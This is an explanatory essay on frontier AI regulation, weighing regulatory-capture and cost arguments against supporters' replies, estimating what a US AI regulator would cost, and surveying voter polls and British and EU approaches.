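Many opponents believe that strict rules would protect the companies they are meant to control. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford testing, lawyers and audits, but their cost could ruin a new competitor. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that slowing frontier AI development by law would turn today's leading companies into a cartel. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it.

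This argument is stronger if the compute threshold is low, like the 10²⁵ FLOP in Anthropic's draft that Hot Air (2026) criticises. A training run of that size takes about 6.9 million chip-hours on H200s, or about $17 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. A well-funded start-up could pay that, but it might have no spare money for a safety department and no income while it waited for approval.

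A shortage of assessors could do similar damage even if the thresholds were right. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* compares this to a city where so few firms are allowed to inspect bridges that engineers wait most of a year for an appointment. Instapundit's *America’s AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles* quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, making the same point about the government's existing informal reviews. A rich developer can survive an unexplained delay, but a start-up that publishes open models may not.

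Opponents also doubt that officials know enough to write the rules. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* argues that nobody in government can or should try to work out how to regulate AI, and that the companies creating the disruption should draw up the rules together. Badly informed officials could require expensive tests that miss the real dangers, and a law that takes years to pass may cover technology that is no longer in use.

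If AI can speed up medical research as much as Amodei hopes, regulatory delays would also cause deaths, because some patients would not live to receive a treatment that came a year late. No one will trace those deaths to a regulator, so officials have a reason to be too cautious. Sacks calls the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and says the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft take years. He expects China to win the AI race if American models have to wait as long.

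### How supporters answer

Supporters can address the concern about small companies by writing better thresholds. LawAI (2025) recommended combining compute thresholds with exemptions and several tiers of duties. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach. As Amuse on X describes it, only a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed assessor to monitor it continuously. Anthropic's June framework also had a financial test, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The start-up with the $17 million training run would escape the heaviest duties under either proposal. The drawback is that a small company with an efficient, dangerous model would escape them too.

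Capture is a real risk, but it can produce weak rules as well as rules that burden start-ups. Anthropic's draft would have limited the government's power to stop Anthropic, which would have put little burden on start-ups. The large companies don't agree on a single plan. Altman, Musk and Nadella praised Hassabis's proposal for an industry-run regulator, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. A legislature can reduce capture by listening to people without a financial interest in the rules, and by refusing to let companies choose their own evaluators.

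Ramzanali and Lenhart answer the argument about expertise by proposing a new agency with technical and legal staff. They point out that even FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, relies on securities laws and a public supervisor, which an industry body for AI would lack. The government lacks experts partly because it has not hired them, so the shortage is a reason to hire more before giving officials the power to block models.

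The harm from a delay depends on what the law delays. Amodei's waiting period would postpone a new model's use in building later models, but hospitals could still buy the new model, and existing models would remain available. Patients would lose more under a power to block releases. Legislators could limit that harm with published criteria and deadlines, which companies do not have under the informal system that stopped Anthropic's models in June. If a company caused a disaster, the shutdown that followed might last longer than any delay under these rules, although nobody can say how likely that is.

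### What would a regulator cost?

According to LawAI, the Great American AI Act would have moved CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, out of NIST and given it $100 million a year. The centre would have administered the audits and disclosure rules. For comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot block them, has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

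The following estimate compares a regulator that mainly collects reports and supervises auditors with one that can block models. It assumes five frontier developers. The smaller regulator has six evaluators at each developer, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, and the larger one has thirty. The other staff numbers are guesses. The lower cost per person, $340,000 including overheads, is close to that of the National Transportation Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The higher cost per person allows for specialists' salaries and computing power.

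| | Reports and audits | Power to block models |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | 30 | 150 |
| Model testers | 50 | 150 |
| Incident analysts and investigators | 30 | 60 |
| Lawyers, standards and licensing staff, administration | 60 | 140 |
| Total staff | 170 | 500 |
| Yearly cost at $340,000 each | $58 million | $170 million |
| Yearly cost at $600,000 each | $102 million | $300 million |

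The proposed $100 million would roughly cover the smaller regulator, but the larger one would need up to three times as much. Neither sum is large for this industry. If five companies shared the $300 million through fees, each would pay $60 million, or 1.2% of the revenue at which the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties begin. Hiring would be harder than finding the money, because the agency would need hundreds of specialists from a small field, and the companies can pay them far more.

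### What do voters want?

Polls suggest that voters in both parties distrust the companies. Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters in late 2025 for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against preemption. Only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans said they trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". 81% of Democrats and independents and 74% of Republicans agreed that "large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy". Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) also reports that 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to work to block preemption. The one-sided wording of the statement about influence probably increased agreement, but it does not easily explain why the parties answered so similarly.

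More recent polls had similar results. In October 2026 Reuters and Ipsos found that most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, though NDTV Profit's report of the poll doesn't give the question or describe the sample. In an NBC News exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is weak evidence of concern about frontier safety, because many people object to data centres over electricity bills. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, has named those costs as a priority.

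Public hostility may already have made the industry more careful about political spending. Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterms, according to a journalist quoted by Zvi. But voters who want stronger oversight may not have decided between audits and a ban, and Trump does not face another election.

### Britain and the European Union

The British government could pass a law more easily than Congress because it normally controls a majority in the House of Commons, but it has so far preferred not to. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the UK's presidency of the G20 next year to develop a "new global code" for AI. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in September that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*).

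Narayan claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the necessary data centres and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated English law. A developer can train on material it owns or has licensed, and if it copies other material without permission, it risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. Getty Images dropped part of its case against the developer Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

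The argument about data centres is weak as well. Narayan put British capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts, and a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need roughly a third of that under the assumptions used earlier for H200 chips. Most of the capacity is used for other work, but the government expects it to grow to between 3.3 and 6.3 gigawatts by 2030, and Narayan himself wants more. The shortage cannot serve as a permanent safety rule, because ministers are trying to end it. Buyers says Britain has no law specifically for frontier models.

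The European Union has the opposite problem, a law with large fines but little record of enforcement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the AI Act with American state bills and finds that governments still disagree about key definitions and which companies to cover. The European Commission has to settle such questions case by case, and its AI Office had only about 125 staff for the whole Act in 2025. The Commission does not appear to have fined any frontier developer by early December, four months after it gained the power to do so. A careful investigation can easily take longer than that, so it is too early to call the law a failure. But the Commission can already demand documents about the summer's break-ins, and whether it does so would be an early sign of how it intends to use its powers.
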